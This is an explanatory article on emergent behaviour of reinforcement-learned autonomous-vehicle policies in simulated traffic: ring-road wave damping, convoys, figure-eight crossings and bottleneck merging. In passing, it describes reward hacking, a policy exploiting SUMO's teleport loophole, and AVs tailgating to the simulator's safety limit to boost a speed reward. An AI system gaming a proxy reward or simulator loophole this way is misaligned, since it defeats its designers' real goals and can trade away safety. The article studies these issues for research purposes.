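# Unexpected collective behaviour in learned driving policies: weaving, queues and jams, and how to interpret them

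## How traffic jams form and how driving policies are learned

A driving policy is a rule that decides what a vehicle does based on what it observes, such as how hard to accelerate, whether to change lane or which road to take. Programmers can write such a rule by hand, but since the late 2010s researchers have also used reinforcement learning to find one. In this kind of machine learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Training nearly always happens in simulated traffic, because it can take millions of attempts and policies crash often early in training.

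An autonomous vehicle (AV) is a vehicle in which a computer makes the driving decisions. Mixed traffic combines AVs with vehicles driven by humans or simulated humans. Researchers who train AVs for mixed traffic usually want a benefit for the traffic as a whole, such as shorter journeys or fewer jams, and the trained cars often work towards it in ways nobody programmed. For example, one car steadies a whole ring of traffic, and another stops on a ramp and never joins the motorway. Explaining such behaviour requires some knowledge of traffic physics, especially how a jam can form on a road with nothing blocking it, and of how a policy learns.

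### Twenty-two drivers on a circular track

In an experiment published in 2008, a group of Japanese physicists put 22 cars on a circular track 230 metres round and asked the drivers to keep to a steady 30 km/h. The track had no junctions, slopes or narrow places. The cars began evenly spaced and at the same speed, which traffic researchers call uniform flow. *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam* (Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues, 2009) describes how a jam formed by itself about ten minutes later. Cars came briefly to a standstill, and the patch of stopped cars moved backwards round the track. This is a stop-and-go wave, a band of braking that travels against the direction of traffic, often with no outside cause.

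An experiment at one density cannot show the density at which jams begin, so several of the same physicists ran another at a range of densities. In *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013), students drove between 10 and 40 identical cars at a time around a 314-metre ring in the Nagoya Dome, a baseball stadium, while a laser scanner recorded every car's position. Traffic stayed smooth with 25 cars and jammed with 28 or more, which puts the critical density between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre. The original experiment, with 22 cars on a 230-metre ring, was just above that range at 0.096.

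Those figures come almost entirely from the second day. On the first day, the spread of speeds did not grow with the number of cars, even with 40 on the track. Tadaki and colleagues attributed this to extreme caution, because the students did not seem to be driving at the requested speed. They excluded that day's sessions, apart from the warm-ups. That was reasonable, but the excluded sessions are still evidence that whether a ring jams depends on how people drive as well as on how many cars there are. This is why a few cars driven differently can be expected to make a difference.

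Cars on small circular tracks also stay below about 12 metres per second, far under motorway speed, as Szaksz, Molnar and colleagues (2025) point out. Their remedy is a "virtual ring" on a straight road, in which the computer-controlled car at the head of a line responds by radio to the last car as if that car were driving in front. Tadaki and colleagues make a cruder check by comparing their stadium experiment with a Japanese expressway. Cars on the expressway travel about three times as fast and need about three times the room, and its critical density, about 25 cars per kilometre, is roughly a third of the stadium's, as the extra spacing would predict.

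### How to read a time-space diagram

Jams of this kind are hard to see from inside a car but show up clearly on a time-space diagram. The diagram has time along the bottom, position up the side, and one line per vehicle. A steeper line means a faster car, and a flat stretch means a stopped one. On a ring, a line that runs off the top comes back in at the bottom.

Uniform flow gives evenly spaced parallel lines. In a stop-and-go wave each line goes flat for a while, slightly later and slightly further back than the line of the car ahead, so the flat pieces stack up into a band that slopes down to the right while the cars' own lines climb. The slope of the band is the speed of the wave. In one of the stadium sessions with 30 cars it was about 20 km/h backwards, or some five and a half metres every second. The band moves back because cars drive out of the front of the jam while others run into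 the rear, so the jam keeps its shape and changes its members. (Some authors swap the axes. Tadaki and colleagues plot time upwards, and there a stopped car shows as a vertical line.)

### The simulated human driver

To train an AV among human drivers without any humans, researchers need an equation for the humans. A car-following model gives a simulated driver's acceleration from three quantities: the gap to the car ahead, the driver's own speed, and the difference between the two cars' speeds. The one that turns up most often in this field is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), from Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*:

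$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right], \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the driver's speed, $s$ is the bumper-to-bumper gap, and $\Delta v$ is the driver's speed minus the leader's, which is positive when the driver is closing in. The first two terms in the bracket describe driving on an empty road, where the driver accelerates at up to $a$ and eases off near the desired speed $v_0$. The exponent $\delta$, usually 4, sets how late the easing starts. The last term represents braking and compares the desired gap $s^*$ with the actual gap $s$. The desired gap is the sum of a standstill distance $s_0$, the speed multiplied by a time gap $T$, and an allowance for closing in, in which $b$ is the driver's comfortable deceleration.

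In *Learning Generalizable Multi-Lane Mixed-Autonomy Behaviors in Single Lane Representations of Traffic*, Kreidieh, Zhao and colleagues (2022) give their simulated humans a desired speed of 30 m/s, a time gap of 1 second, a standstill distance of 2 metres, a maximum acceleration of 1.3 m/s² and a comfortable deceleration of 2 m/s². When such a driver follows another car at a steady 20 m/s, the desired gap is 22 metres, and the gap at which acceleration is zero is about 24.6 metres. If the leader abruptly slows to 18 m/s, the allowance for closing in adds 12.4 metres to the desired gap before the actual gap has changed, and the driver brakes at about 1.5 m/s².

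Treiber and colleagues themselves used a more sluggish driver, with a time gap of 1.6 seconds and an acceleration of 0.73 m/s², to reproduce jams on German motorways. Both sets of numbers are plausible and both are described as human driving, but a policy trained among drivers with one set has not been exposed to drivers with the other.

The older Optimal Velocity Model (OVM) is simpler. Each gap has a best speed, higher for longer gaps, and the driver accelerates or brakes in proportion to the difference between that speed and the current one. Bando, Hasebe and colleagues, in *Analysis of Optimal Velocity Model with Explicit Delay*, call the constant of proportionality the driver's sensitivity. The basic model leaves out the speed of the car ahead. Treiber and colleagues object that this makes its drivers crash unless they correct their speed unrealistically fast, and that real drivers brake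 harder than they accelerate. But Orosz, Wilson and Stépán (2010), in *Traffic jams*, find that the OVM reproduces almost every kind of traffic behaviour at least qualitatively, and note that the IDM also has faults, including needlessly hard braking in some situations.

### Why uniform flow breaks down

Uniform flow is an equilibrium in both models. When every car has the same gap and the same speed, no driver has a reason to change either. If one driver slows slightly, the driver behind takes a moment to react, and the gap shrinks in the meantime. To restore the gap, the follower has to drive slower than the leader for a while. The third driver therefore faces a larger drop in speed than the second did, and brakes harder. Each driver slows only a little more than the one ahead, but over twenty cars this can add up to enough to bring a car to a stop.

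Engineers call this string instability. Orosz and colleagues state the condition for avoiding it: treat the leader's motion as an input and the follower's as an output, and require the output to be smaller than the input at every frequency of disturbance. The OVM is simple enough to test by hand. If $k$ is the driver's sensitivity, $f$ the steepness with which the best speed rises with the gap, and $\omega$ the frequency at which the leader's speed wobbles, then the formula that Bando and colleagues derive, with the driver's reaction delay set to zero, gives

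$$\frac{\text{follower's wobble}}{\text{leader's wobble}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1-\dfrac{\omega^2}{kf}\right)^2 + \left(\dfrac{\omega}{f}\right)^2}}$$

For slow wobbles this exceeds 1 whenever $f$ is greater than $k/2$, so traffic is unstable when drivers' target speeds depend steeply on the gap and the drivers are slow to reach them. Bando and colleagues fitted a sensitivity of 2 per second and a greatest steepness of 1.44 per second to Japanese motorways. With these values, the worst wobble has a period of nearly seven seconds and grows by about 5 per cent from each car to the next. Over 22 cars it nearly triples, and on a ring the disturbance then comes round again.

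The steepness depends on the gap, so the instability depends on how crowded the road is. Treiber and colleagues found that uniform flow in the IDM is stable at very low and very high densities and unstable in between. They also found that fully grown jams in the model travel backwards at about 15 km/h, the speed that detectors on real motorways record. The instability is worse when drivers accelerate more weakly, follow more closely, or are willing to brake late and hard.

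There is also a range of densities in which small disturbances die out but large ones grow. Traffic in that range can run smoothly for a long time and then jam permanently after one driver brakes too hard. Orosz and colleagues show that slower reactions widen the range considerably. Estimates of human reaction time vary. Orosz and colleagues put it at 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, while Bando and colleagues use about 0.1 seconds. They find that a delay that short hardly matters, because most of the lag between one car and the next comes from the time it takes to change speed.

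Some traffic engineers doubt that instability fully explains jams. They hold that every jam has a bottleneck behind it and that a "phantom" jam is one whose cause nobody has found. The ring experiments are strong evidence that some jams form without a bottleneck, although Treiber and colleagues agree that most real breakdowns begin just upstream of a ramp, a hill or a lane closure. *Noise-induced transition to stop-and-go waves in single-file traffic* (2025) instead attributes the waves to the random unsteadiness in everyone's driving, by analogy with a pendulum that behaves differently when its pivot shakes. Treiber and colleagues observe that some well-known models produce no jams at all without randomness. An AV that damps disturbances helps whether instability or randomness causes the waves, but how much it has to do, and for how long, may depend on which it is.

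### How a policy learns to drive

Kreidieh and colleagues train AVs on such a ring, in a set-up that includes every part of reinforcement learning. The cars circulate in a single lane. IDM equations control most of them, and a learned policy controls the rest.

At each step the policy receives an observation: the AV's own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, now and at a few earlier moments. It returns an action, here an acceleration. The simulator moves all the vehicles forward by a fraction of a second, and the AV receives a reward, which is a single number:

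$$r = -0.005\,(v - V_{eq})^2 - 0.1\,(\text{acceleration})^2$$

$V_{eq}$ is the speed at which the whole ring would travel in uniform flow. A car receives the maximum reward, zero, when it holds exactly that speed without accelerating or braking. Driving 2 m/s too slowly reduces the reward by 0.02 per step. Accelerating at 1 m/s² reduces it by 0.1, five times as much, so the reward encourages gentle corrections even though the car spends longer at the wrong speed.

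The policy is a function with many adjustable parameters, typically a neural network. At first its accelerations are close to random. The training program runs the simulation, adds up the rewards over the run (counting later ones slightly less) and adjusts the parameters slightly to make actions that led to higher totals more likely. It repeats this many thousands of times. Training uses no examples of good driving, so the policy ends up with a driving style that scored well on that road among those simulated humans.

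The designers' true objective is less congestion and less wasted fuel for everyone. The reward above is a proxy reward, a measurable quantity that the policy maximises instead, and it depends on one car's speed and use of the pedals. Kreidieh and colleagues made it local on purpose, because with several AVs on the road it is hard to work out which one made traffic smoother. Using this proxy is fairly safe on a single-lane ring. Nobody can overtake, so in the long run all the cars must average the same speed, and one car can hardly hold the ideal speed for long while the others do badly. A second lane or an exit removes that guarantee. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy scores well on the proxy reward but badly on the true objective.

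### SUMO and Flow

Most experiments in this field run in SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator. It is microscopic, which means it moves each vehicle individually instead of treating traffic as a fluid. SUMO is usable for reinforcement learning because its TraCI interface, listed on the project's home page, Eclipse SUMO's *Simulation of Urban MObility*, lets an outside program control vehicles and traffic lights during a simulation.

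Flow is a framework that connects a traffic simulator, either SUMO or Aimsun, to a library of learning algorithms. It lets a researcher describe a road, a mix of vehicles and a reward in a few lines of code. On each step, Flow reads the positions and speeds from the simulator, passes the AVs' observations to the policy, sends the chosen accelerations back and computes the reward. Its developers were interested in unexpected behaviour from the start, and the project's home page, *A deep reinforcement learning framework*, presents the emergent behaviour of trained vehicles as a source of insight into what automation could do for traffic.

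A policy also learns from the quirks of the simulator it trains in. SUMO's simulations are deterministic unless the user adds randomness, according to its documentation. A perfectly even ring of identical IDM drivers would therefore circulate forever without a jam, and Kreidieh and colleagues add random noise to every simulated human's acceleration. SUMO also removes stuck cars. If the first vehicle at a junction stays below 0.1 m/s for 300 seconds, the default limit, SUMO treats it as gridlocked and "teleports" it to the next free stretch of road. This is a sensible way to keep a city-sized simulation from seizing up, but it also lets any car that waits five minutes get past the junction, and reinforcement learning is good at finding such loopholes.

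The ring is also a simplification. On an open road, a car affects the traffic behind it but has almost no influence on the traffic ahead. On a small ring, the traffic behind is also the traffic ahead, so an AV can change its own leader's behaviour by sending a disturbance around the ring. Kreidieh and colleagues warn that this coupling is likely to produce undesirable emergent behaviours that work only on the ring, and they train on progressively larger rings to weaken it.

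### Emergent behaviour and unintended behaviour

Emergent behaviour is a pattern, in the policy or in the traffic, that nobody specified and that arises from training and interaction. The term is neutral, although "emergent" is often used loosely to mean "unwelcome". The blog post *Shockwave traffic jam recreated for first time* (2008) uses the ring jam as a textbook example. Each driver slows down when the car ahead is close and speeds up when it is not, and a jam forms even though nothing in those rules describes one.

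Unintended behaviour is behaviour the designers did not want. When a single AV removes the waves from a ring, its behaviour is emergent but intended, because its designers asked for smooth traffic and left the method open. The behaviour of the car that stops on the ramp is emergent and unintended. Behaviour can also be unintended without being emergent. For example, if a programmer mistakenly reverses the sign of the speed difference in the IDM, the code itself specifies that simulated drivers brake less the faster they close in on the car ahead.

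A surprising behaviour may be a discovery or a bug. To tell which, researchers need to explain why it earned a high reward.

### Four explanations for a surprising behaviour

Four explanations cover the cases in this field, and more than one can hold for the same behaviour.

A learned behaviour may help because of a real property of traffic, such as the instability of uniform flow. If so, it should still work in a different simulator, and a derived policy, a simple hand-written rule that copies the behaviour, should bring much the same benefit.

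The behaviour may come from a flawed objective, meaning that the policy was trained to maximise a proxy reward that differs from the true objective. If so, correcting the reward without changing the road or the other drivers should make the behaviour go away.

A behaviour is a simulator artefact if it earns reward only because the simulator departs from reality. A car that waits to be teleported would be an example. The remedy is to fix the simulator and leave the reward unchanged.

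When individual and collective interests conflict, each vehicle does the best it can for itself, given what the others are doing, and all of them end up worse off than they could have been. This can happen even when the simulator is accurate and the reward perfectly describes what each traveller wants, because the loss comes from how the travellers' choices affect one another.

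## One car that removes the waves on a ring road, and convoys that beat the predicted speed

Research on AVs that learn to smooth traffic began with a ring of simulated cars much like the Japanese one. In *Emergent Behaviors in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) trained AVs to improve mixed traffic without specifying how. The AVs learned stabilisation, in which an AV damps stop-and-go waves, and platooning, in which several AVs follow one another closely in a convoy. Control engineers had already worked out both techniques by hand and knew that they make a ring road more efficient. The paper also reports that traffic can exceed "a theoretical velocity limit".

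It is reassuring when a learned policy rediscovers known techniques, but more suspicious when it beats a theoretical limit, because the usual cause is a bug in the simulation or a misunderstanding of the limit. Here the cause is mostly a misunderstanding, and the arithmetic is short enough to check by hand.

### One AV among 21 simulated humans

*Flow* (Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the framework of the same name, gives the fullest account of the ring experiments. The ring held 22 cars, each 5 metres long, in a single lane. Of these, 21 followed the IDM equations with some random noise, and a learned policy controlled the other, the AV. During training, the ring's length varied from 220 to 270 metres, which exposed the policy to a range of densities. The tests covered a slightly wider range, from 210 to 290 metres. The reward was the average speed of all 22 cars minus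 a penalty on the AV's acceleration.

The AV observed its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. It had no information about the ring's length, although the best speed depends on that length. In the tests, the AV drove like a simulated human while waves formed, and then the learned policy took over.

Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of tiny neural network, one with a small memory of earlier observations and one with none. The memoryless network had two hidden layers of three units each, with fewer than thirty adjustable numbers in total.

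Both networks removed the waves at every density in the training range and brought the ring close to its uniform-flow speed. The network with a memory reached that speed fastest. Both also did well on rings shorter and longer than any in training. Surprisingly, policies trained among noise-free simulated humans still worked when the researchers added noise at test time. A policy that had only learned the timing of one deterministic simulation would probably have failed that test.

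### Where the figure of 4.82 m/s comes from

On a 260-metre ring, each of the 22 cars has 260/22 = 11.82 metres of road. The car itself takes up 5 metres, which leaves a gap of 6.82 metres. With the IDM settings given earlier (30 m/s desired speed, 1-second time gap, 2 metres at a standstill) and no acceleration or speed difference, the IDM equation reduces to

$$1-\left(\frac{v}{30}\right)^4 = \left(\frac{2+v}{6.82}\right)^2$$

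At such low speeds the fourth-power term is below a thousandth, so the solution is very nearly $v = 6.82 - 2 = 4.82$ m/s. On a 230-metre ring the gap is 5.45 metres, and the same calculation gives 3.45 m/s. In slow traffic, a simulated human keeps a gap of 2 metres plus one metre for every metre per second of speed.

This rule suggests how a memoryless policy could work on a ring whose length it cannot observe. On every ring in the range, uniform flow has a gap in metres equal to the speed in metres per second plus two. A policy that holds its speed when this relation is met, and reacts to the car ahead in a way that damps disturbances, would reach the right speed on all of them. This mechanism is a guess based on the equation, and nobody has confirmed it from the network's weights.

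### Why the hand-designed controller was slower

Wu and colleagues compared the learned policies with two controllers that other researchers had written for an experiment with real cars. The first, FollowerStopper, holds a fixed target speed while the gap is more than 6 metres. Below that, it shifts towards the speed of the car ahead as the gap shrinks, and below 4.5 metres it commands a stop. These distances lengthen when the AV is closing in on the car ahead. The second, PI with Saturation, estimates the right speed by averaging the AV's own past speeds, and drives up to 1 m/s faster than this average when a large gap opens.

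On the 260-metre ring, FollowerStopper settled at 4.15 m/s, well short of 4.82 m/s. PI with Saturation did well on that ring, which its settings suited, and on less crowded ones. On more crowded rings, it slowed almost to the speed of jammed traffic.

The figure of 4.15 m/s depends on how the researchers used FollowerStopper. They had to give the controller a target speed, and 4.15 m/s was the highest fixed target at which it still removed the waves. It often failed when given a higher target from the start, even one well below 4.82 m/s. But when Wu and colleagues started with a low target and raised it later, the controller could reach the higher speed.

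Adding up the gaps on the ring suggests a reason. The 22 gaps on a 260-metre ring always total 150 metres. At a steady 4.15 m/s, each of the 21 simulated humans keeps a gap of about 6.15 metres, which uses 129 metres and leaves about 21 metres in front of the AV. At 4.82 m/s, less than 7 metres is left. The AV needs this gap to absorb a wave, because it can hold its speed and let the gap shrink when the car ahead brakes. A low target speed opens a gap large enough to absorb a fully grown jam, and a short gap is enough once the jam has gone.

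A policy that adjusts its own speed can go through both stages without help. This fits the *Flow* paper's observation that the learned policies, especially the memoryless one, left larger openings in the traffic than the hand-designed controllers did. The learned policies are unlikely to have kept such openings for long, because every extra metre in front of the AV slows the whole ring by about 0.05 m/s, and a permanent opening of 20 metres would have held it to about 4.2 m/s. The large openings probably appeared while the AV was still clearing the jam. By the same arithmetic, FollowerStopper should have the largest opening once traffic settles at 4.15 m/s, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's comparison unless the comparison mainly reflects that early period.

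A gap ahead of the AV does no harm on a single-lane road. Wu and colleagues point out that on a wider road it would invite other drivers to cut in, and they suggest accounting for this when designing rewards for such roads. Once other cars fill the gap, the AV can no longer use it to damp a wave.

### Removing the hints from the reward

One could object that the reward already specified part of the solution. An AV that loses points for accelerating will tend towards a constant speed, and driving at a constant speed removes the waves. An earlier version of the reward specified even more of the solution. *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed-Autonomy Traffic*, a set of slides by Wu, Vinitsky and colleagues from August 2017, lists the reward for the one-AV ring as the deviation from a target velocity.

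Yan, Kreidieh and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Automatic Control of Vehicular Systems with Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded the AV only for the average speed of all 22 vehicles, on rings of 230 to 270 metres. The AV again converged to a constant speed and damped the waves at every density, so the acceleration penalty in the earlier method did not cause this behaviour. They also trained a policy by the earlier method, with the penalty, and it performed about the same.

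The AV also learned to damp the waves when its reward was based only on its own speed. This is expected on a single lane, where all the cars have to average the same speed.

The derived policy has a single setting, a target speed tuned separately for each ring length. Below the target the AV accelerates at three quarters of its maximum, and above the target it brakes at three quarters of its maximum. The rule can ignore the car ahead because SUMO's collision checks were on throughout. The learned policies nearly matched the derived policy without access to the length of the ring. A constant, well-chosen speed therefore accounts for most of the benefit, and the network contributes by finding that speed from local observations. The result also gives context for FollowerStopper's 4.15 m/s, since a hand-written rule can do as well as a learned one if it is tuned well for the particular ring.

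The behaviour has therefore persisted through several changes of reward. It probably does not depend on the exact settings of the simulated drivers either, since Yan and colleagues' default driver keeps a gap of 2.5 metres at a standstill instead of 2. However, all these experiments used SUMO, so they cannot rule out that a quirk of that simulator causes the behaviour.

### Convoys that exceed the limit

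For the convoy experiments, Wu and colleagues used a 230-metre ring with 22 cars and made three to eleven consecutive cars AVs. Unlike the single AV, these could observe every vehicle on the ring. The average speed settled at 3.70 m/s with three AVs and 4.44 m/s with eleven. These speeds are 7 and 29 per cent above the supposed limit, the ring's uniform-flow speed of 3.45 m/s.

The limit is the steady speed when all 22 drivers are simulated humans, modelled with the IDM, who share 230 metres of road evenly. An AV does not have to keep the gap that an IDM driver would, and the AVs learned to follow more closely. This left more road for the other drivers, who could then go faster. The August 2017 slides call the effect a "tailgating speedup".

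The reported speeds are enough to estimate how close the AVs were. If $m$ of the cars are AVs, $v$ is the speed of the ring and $g$ is the average gap in front of an AV, then in steady traffic the gaps have to satisfy

$$(22-m)(v+2) + m\,g = 230 - 22\times 5 = 120 \text{ metres}$$

The gaps in the table below are a reconstruction from this equation, and only the speeds in the second and third rows are measurements.

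| AVs on the ring | Speed | Gap in front of each human | Average gap left for each AV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.45 m/s | 5.45 m | none |
| 3 | 3.70 m/s | 5.70 m | about 3.9 m |
| 11 | 4.44 m/s | 6.44 m | about 4.5 m |

The human drivers leave longer gaps than before because they are driving faster, and the AVs make room for these by keeping their own gaps short. A single AV would raise the speed on the 230-metre ring only to about 3.7 m/s, even if it drove bumper to bumper with the car ahead.

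The convoy formed partly because the designers placed the AVs next to one another, and the cars could not change places on a single lane. The AVs themselves learned to keep short gaps. The order of the cars makes no difference in the equation, so eleven scattered AVs with the same gaps would produce the same speed. However, those gaps might be harder for scattered AVs to hold, because they would mostly follow simulated humans, while ten of the eleven AVs in a convoy follow another AV.

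On the web page that accompanies *Flow*, Wu and colleagues report a larger gain of at least 40 per cent over the speed of human driving, with AVs making up only 5 to 10 per cent of traffic. That gain is measured against human traffic, which on the ring has stop-and-go waves. Compared with uniform flow, the gain is almost nothing with one AV and 7 per cent with three. Most of the first AV's benefit comes from removing the jam, and only additional AVs add much by freeing road space.

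### How close is too close?

In both rows of the table, the AV's gap is almost exactly the distance it covers in one second. A simulated human at the same speed would leave 2 metres more. With AV gaps of exactly one second, the equation predicts ring speeds of 3.73 and 4.45 m/s, within 0.03 m/s of the measured speeds.

That number may come from the simulator. Flow has a fail-safe that overrides any driver, learned or not. It limits a car's speed so that, if the car ahead braked as hard as possible, the follower could react after a fixed delay and still stop in time. If both cars have the same speed and brakes, the required gap is the speed multiplied by the delay. If the delay was one second, a common setting in SUMO, the AVs were following as closely as the simulator allowed. The speed part of the reward would have encouraged this, since shorter gaps meant faster traffic.

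This is a conjecture from two data points, but retraining eleven AVs with half the delay would be an easy test. If the conjecture is right, the ring should speed up to nearly 6 m/s. Closer following frees road space, so the convoy effect would not be a simulator artefact, but its size would depend on a safety setting chosen for other reasons.

It is doubtful whether such gaps would be safe. The cars travel at 4.44 m/s (16 km/h) with a gap of 4.5 metres, which is less than a car's length. A computer that reacts quickly could probably stop in time behind a car with similar brakes, but it would need more room if its own car had worse tyres than the one ahead. The speed reward is the same for a comfortable margin as for a near miss. Wu and colleagues list evaluating safety as well as efficiency among the future directions for Flow.

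### One buffer car and a tight platoon

A more recent experiment links the large openings to the short gaps. In *Analysis and Simulation of Cooperative Buffer Strategies for Traffic Wave Mitigation*, Korbmacher, Straub and colleagues (2025) trained every car on a 220-metre ring, with no simulated human drivers. They used 15 to 25 cars and wrote their own simulation instead of using SUMO. Each car had its own network, but all had the same reward, which favoured a speed of 10 m/s, a time gap of one second and a safe distance. During training, randomly chosen cars braked hard for up to three seconds.

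In the fastest arrangement that still withstood disturbances, a single car, which the researchers call the buffer vehicle, kept a very large gap while all the others closed up into a tight platoon. The reward did not assign this role to any car.

Korbmacher and colleagues use the training result only as a source of ideas, then prove mathematically that the arrangement is good. The training result alone is weak evidence because it is the best-performing outcome of an exploratory experiment. The buffer car also scores badly on the part of the reward that favours a one-second gap, so it could simply have learned poorly.

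Let $T_n$ be the time gap of car $n$, meaning its gap divided by its speed, and let $\bar{L}$ be the total length of road between the cars. When all cars drive at the same speed $v$, the gaps have to add up to $\bar{L}$, so

$$v = \frac{\bar{L}}{\sum T_n}$$

Fast traffic therefore needs a small sum of time gaps. Stability pulls the other way. In the simplest version of their linear model, where drivers respond to the gap and to their own speed, long waves die out only if

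$$\sum T_n^2 \ge \alpha$$

where the threshold $\alpha$ is higher when drivers respond more weakly to the gap. Squaring favours inequality. Time gaps of 3 and 3 seconds have the same sum as gaps of 1 and 5, but their squares add up to 18 instead of 26. The cheapest way to reach the threshold is thus to give every car except one the shortest permissible gap and to put all the remaining slack in front of that one car. The proof also covers drivers who respond to the speed of the car ahead.

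An invented example shows the rough size of the effect. Suppose that 20 cars share the 220-metre ring, with gaps totalling 120 metres, and that equal spacing is stable only if every car keeps a time gap of 1.5 seconds. The time gaps then add up to 30 seconds, and traffic moves at 4 m/s. If 19 of the cars keep 1 second instead, the last one needs about 5.1 seconds to keep traffic stable. The total falls to 24.1 seconds and the speed rises to almost 5 m/s, with about 25 metres in front of the buffer car and 5 metres in front of each of the others.

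This explains both results from *Flow*. A single AV cannot make the simulated humans around it follow more closely, so it can only act as the buffer. Several AVs can also shorten their own gaps, and traffic on the ring then moves faster than it could with only human drivers. The buffer idea does not come from SUMO.

The proof applies to small disturbances and long waves in a linear model, so Korbmacher and colleagues also simulated the strategy with the IDM and one other nonlinear model. They found that traffic was steadier and faster over a wide range of settings. Larger platoons developed their own instabilities, which the researchers reduced by sharing the buffer role among several cars. The strategy works only if the buffer car keeps its gap open and the other cars don't widen theirs, because a ring full of cautious drivers with large gaps is stable but slow.

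Cars now on sale would perform poorly in platoons. Korbmacher and colleagues cite several studies in which commercial adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, amplified disturbances even more than human drivers do. Damping disturbances often requires abrupt changes in acceleration, and manufacturers prioritise their customers' comfort over the traffic behind.

Researchers also disagree about how much a ring can teach. Kreidieh, a co-author of the ring experiments, later wrote with colleagues that the behaviours AVs learn on rings "lend little insight" into what they should do in large, real networks. Besides the AV's influence on its own leader, one reason for concern is that all the calculations in this section assume the gaps between cars add up to a fixed total, which they don't on an open road. An AV that drives slightly too slowly there opens an ever-growing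 gap, and one that drives slightly too fast uses up the gap ahead of it, so the AV has to estimate the average speed of the traffic ahead.

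## Cars that make others wait at crossings, bottlenecks and ramps

At crossings, lane closures and ramps, unlike on a ring road, two streams of traffic have to share the same stretch of road. AVs trained in these settings often learn to slow down or stop while human drivers queue behind them. In the best-documented cases, more vehicles get through per hour than before, although the AVs' behaviour must look like a malfunction to the drivers in the queue.

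Much of the evidence comes from Yan and colleagues, who trained AVs on four such roads in SUMO. On a closed figure-eight track, the reward was the average speed of all vehicles. On the three open roads, it was outflow, the number of vehicles leaving per hour. Neither reward included a term for waiting.

### Leading a line round the figure of eight

The figure-eight track is a single lane that crosses itself, with no traffic light. Fourteen cars circulate on it. When simulated humans drive all 14, cars from the two loops take turns at the crossing one by one, as if at a stop sign. When one of the cars was an AV, it learned to slow down until the others had collected behind it, then speed up and lead them through the crossing in one long line.

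Wu and colleagues had already tried a similar 402-metre track in *Flow*. Average speed rises by 57 per cent with one AV and by 150 per cent with 14, according to their table of results. In the text, they describe the gain with 14 AVs as "almost three times", from 5 to 14 m/s, which would be 180 per cent. Rounding could explain the difference, since an average speed of 5.6 m/s with human drivers, rounded down to 5, would fit both figures.

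A rough calculation shows why gathering the cars pays. The crossing divides the track into two loops of 201 metres each. A line of cars shorter than one loop can pass through the crossing, go round and come back without meeting its own tail, so nobody has to give way. Fourteen cars take up 70 metres. If the drivers keep the same gaps as on the ring (2 metres plus one second of travel), the 13 gaps between them add $26 + 13v$ metres. The line therefore fits as long as

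$$96 + 13v < 201$$

which holds up to about 8.1 m/s. At higher speeds the gaps stretch, and the AV gets back to the crossing while the last cars are still using it.

In *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*, Vinitsky, Kreidieh and colleagues report that one AV raised the speed on a 14-car figure of eight from 4.2 to 8.2 m/s. The close match with the calculated 8.1 m/s may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores the width of the crossing. The calculation does explain why the derived policy for this track needs only one setting, a target speed. Yan and colleagues found the best target for each track size by exhaustive search, and the learned policy came close to it on all of them.

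A single line with one-second gaps could reach only about 10 m/s, so it does not explain the 14 m/s that Wu and colleagues report with 14 AVs. The AVs must have followed one another about 0.7 seconds apart or done something else, such as crossing at speed through gaps in the other stream. Wu and colleagues leave the analysis of this behaviour to later work.

Adding more AVs did not always help. In the benchmarks, the best speed fell to 6.4 m/s with seven AVs and 6.0 m/s with 14. In principle, 13 of the 14 AVs could drive just as the humans did and let the other one lead, so the lower speeds probably reflect the difficulty of training many cars at once.

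### Why a bottleneck loses capacity

Vinitsky, Lichtle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimizing Mixed Autonomy Traffic Flow With Decentralized Autonomous Vehicles and Multi-Agent RL*, studied a scaled-down version of the road after the tollbooths on the San Francisco–Oakland Bay Bridge, where four lanes merge into two and then into one. Without autonomous vehicles, there was no congestion when the inflow was below 2,300 vehicles an hour. Above 2,500, a jam almost always formed, and the outflow fell to about 1,550.

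Traffic engineers call this fall the capacity drop. Once a jam has formed, reducing the inflow to just under the critical value does not clear it; the inflow has to stay low for a long time. Holding back a few cars before the jam forms therefore delays traffic much less than clearing the jam afterwards.

In Yan and colleagues' simulations of a bottleneck with the same layout, cars from the two lanes merged without slowing when the inflow was below 2,200 vehicles an hour. At 2,200 or more, they nearly stopped and took turns, one from each lane. At an inflow of 2,600, only 1,476 vehicles an hour got through, although the same road could carry 2,100 if none had to stop.

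In this experiment, a fifth of the vehicles were AVs and no vehicle could change lanes. At low inflows, the AVs drove much like the humans. At 2,200 vehicles an hour and above, they held back near the merge and let a group of cars from the neighbouring lane pass together. Time is lost whenever the merge switches from one lane's cars to the other's, and larger groups mean fewer switches.

### A four-step rule for the bottleneck

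Yan and colleagues based their derived policy for the bottleneck on videos and time-space diagrams of the learned behaviour. At low inflows the AV simply drives like a simulated human. At high inflows it repeats these steps:

1. Find the nearest vehicle behind the AV in the lane that is about to merge with its own.
2. Measure how far that vehicle and the AV are from the merge point.
3. If a human is driving that vehicle, and both are close to the merge, brake hard.
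4. Otherwise, accelerate hard.

"Close" means within two distances, one for each vehicle, and the same pair of distances worked best at every inflow from 2,200 upwards.

Suppose an AV is waiting at the front of the left lane. Human drivers in the right lane go past it until an AV reaches the front of that lane. The left-hand AV then sets off, and the human drivers behind it follow. The right-hand AV stops because human drivers are now coming up beside it. The right of way therefore passes to the other lane only when an AV reaches the front. With 20 per cent AVs, this happens about once every five vehicles on average.

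The derived policy performed about as well as the learned one at most inflows. It did worse at 2,200 vehicles an hour, where the capacity drop begins, because the learned policy was better at preventing the drop. At an inflow of 2,600, the derived policy raised the outflow from 1,476 to 1,787 vehicles an hour, or 21 per cent.

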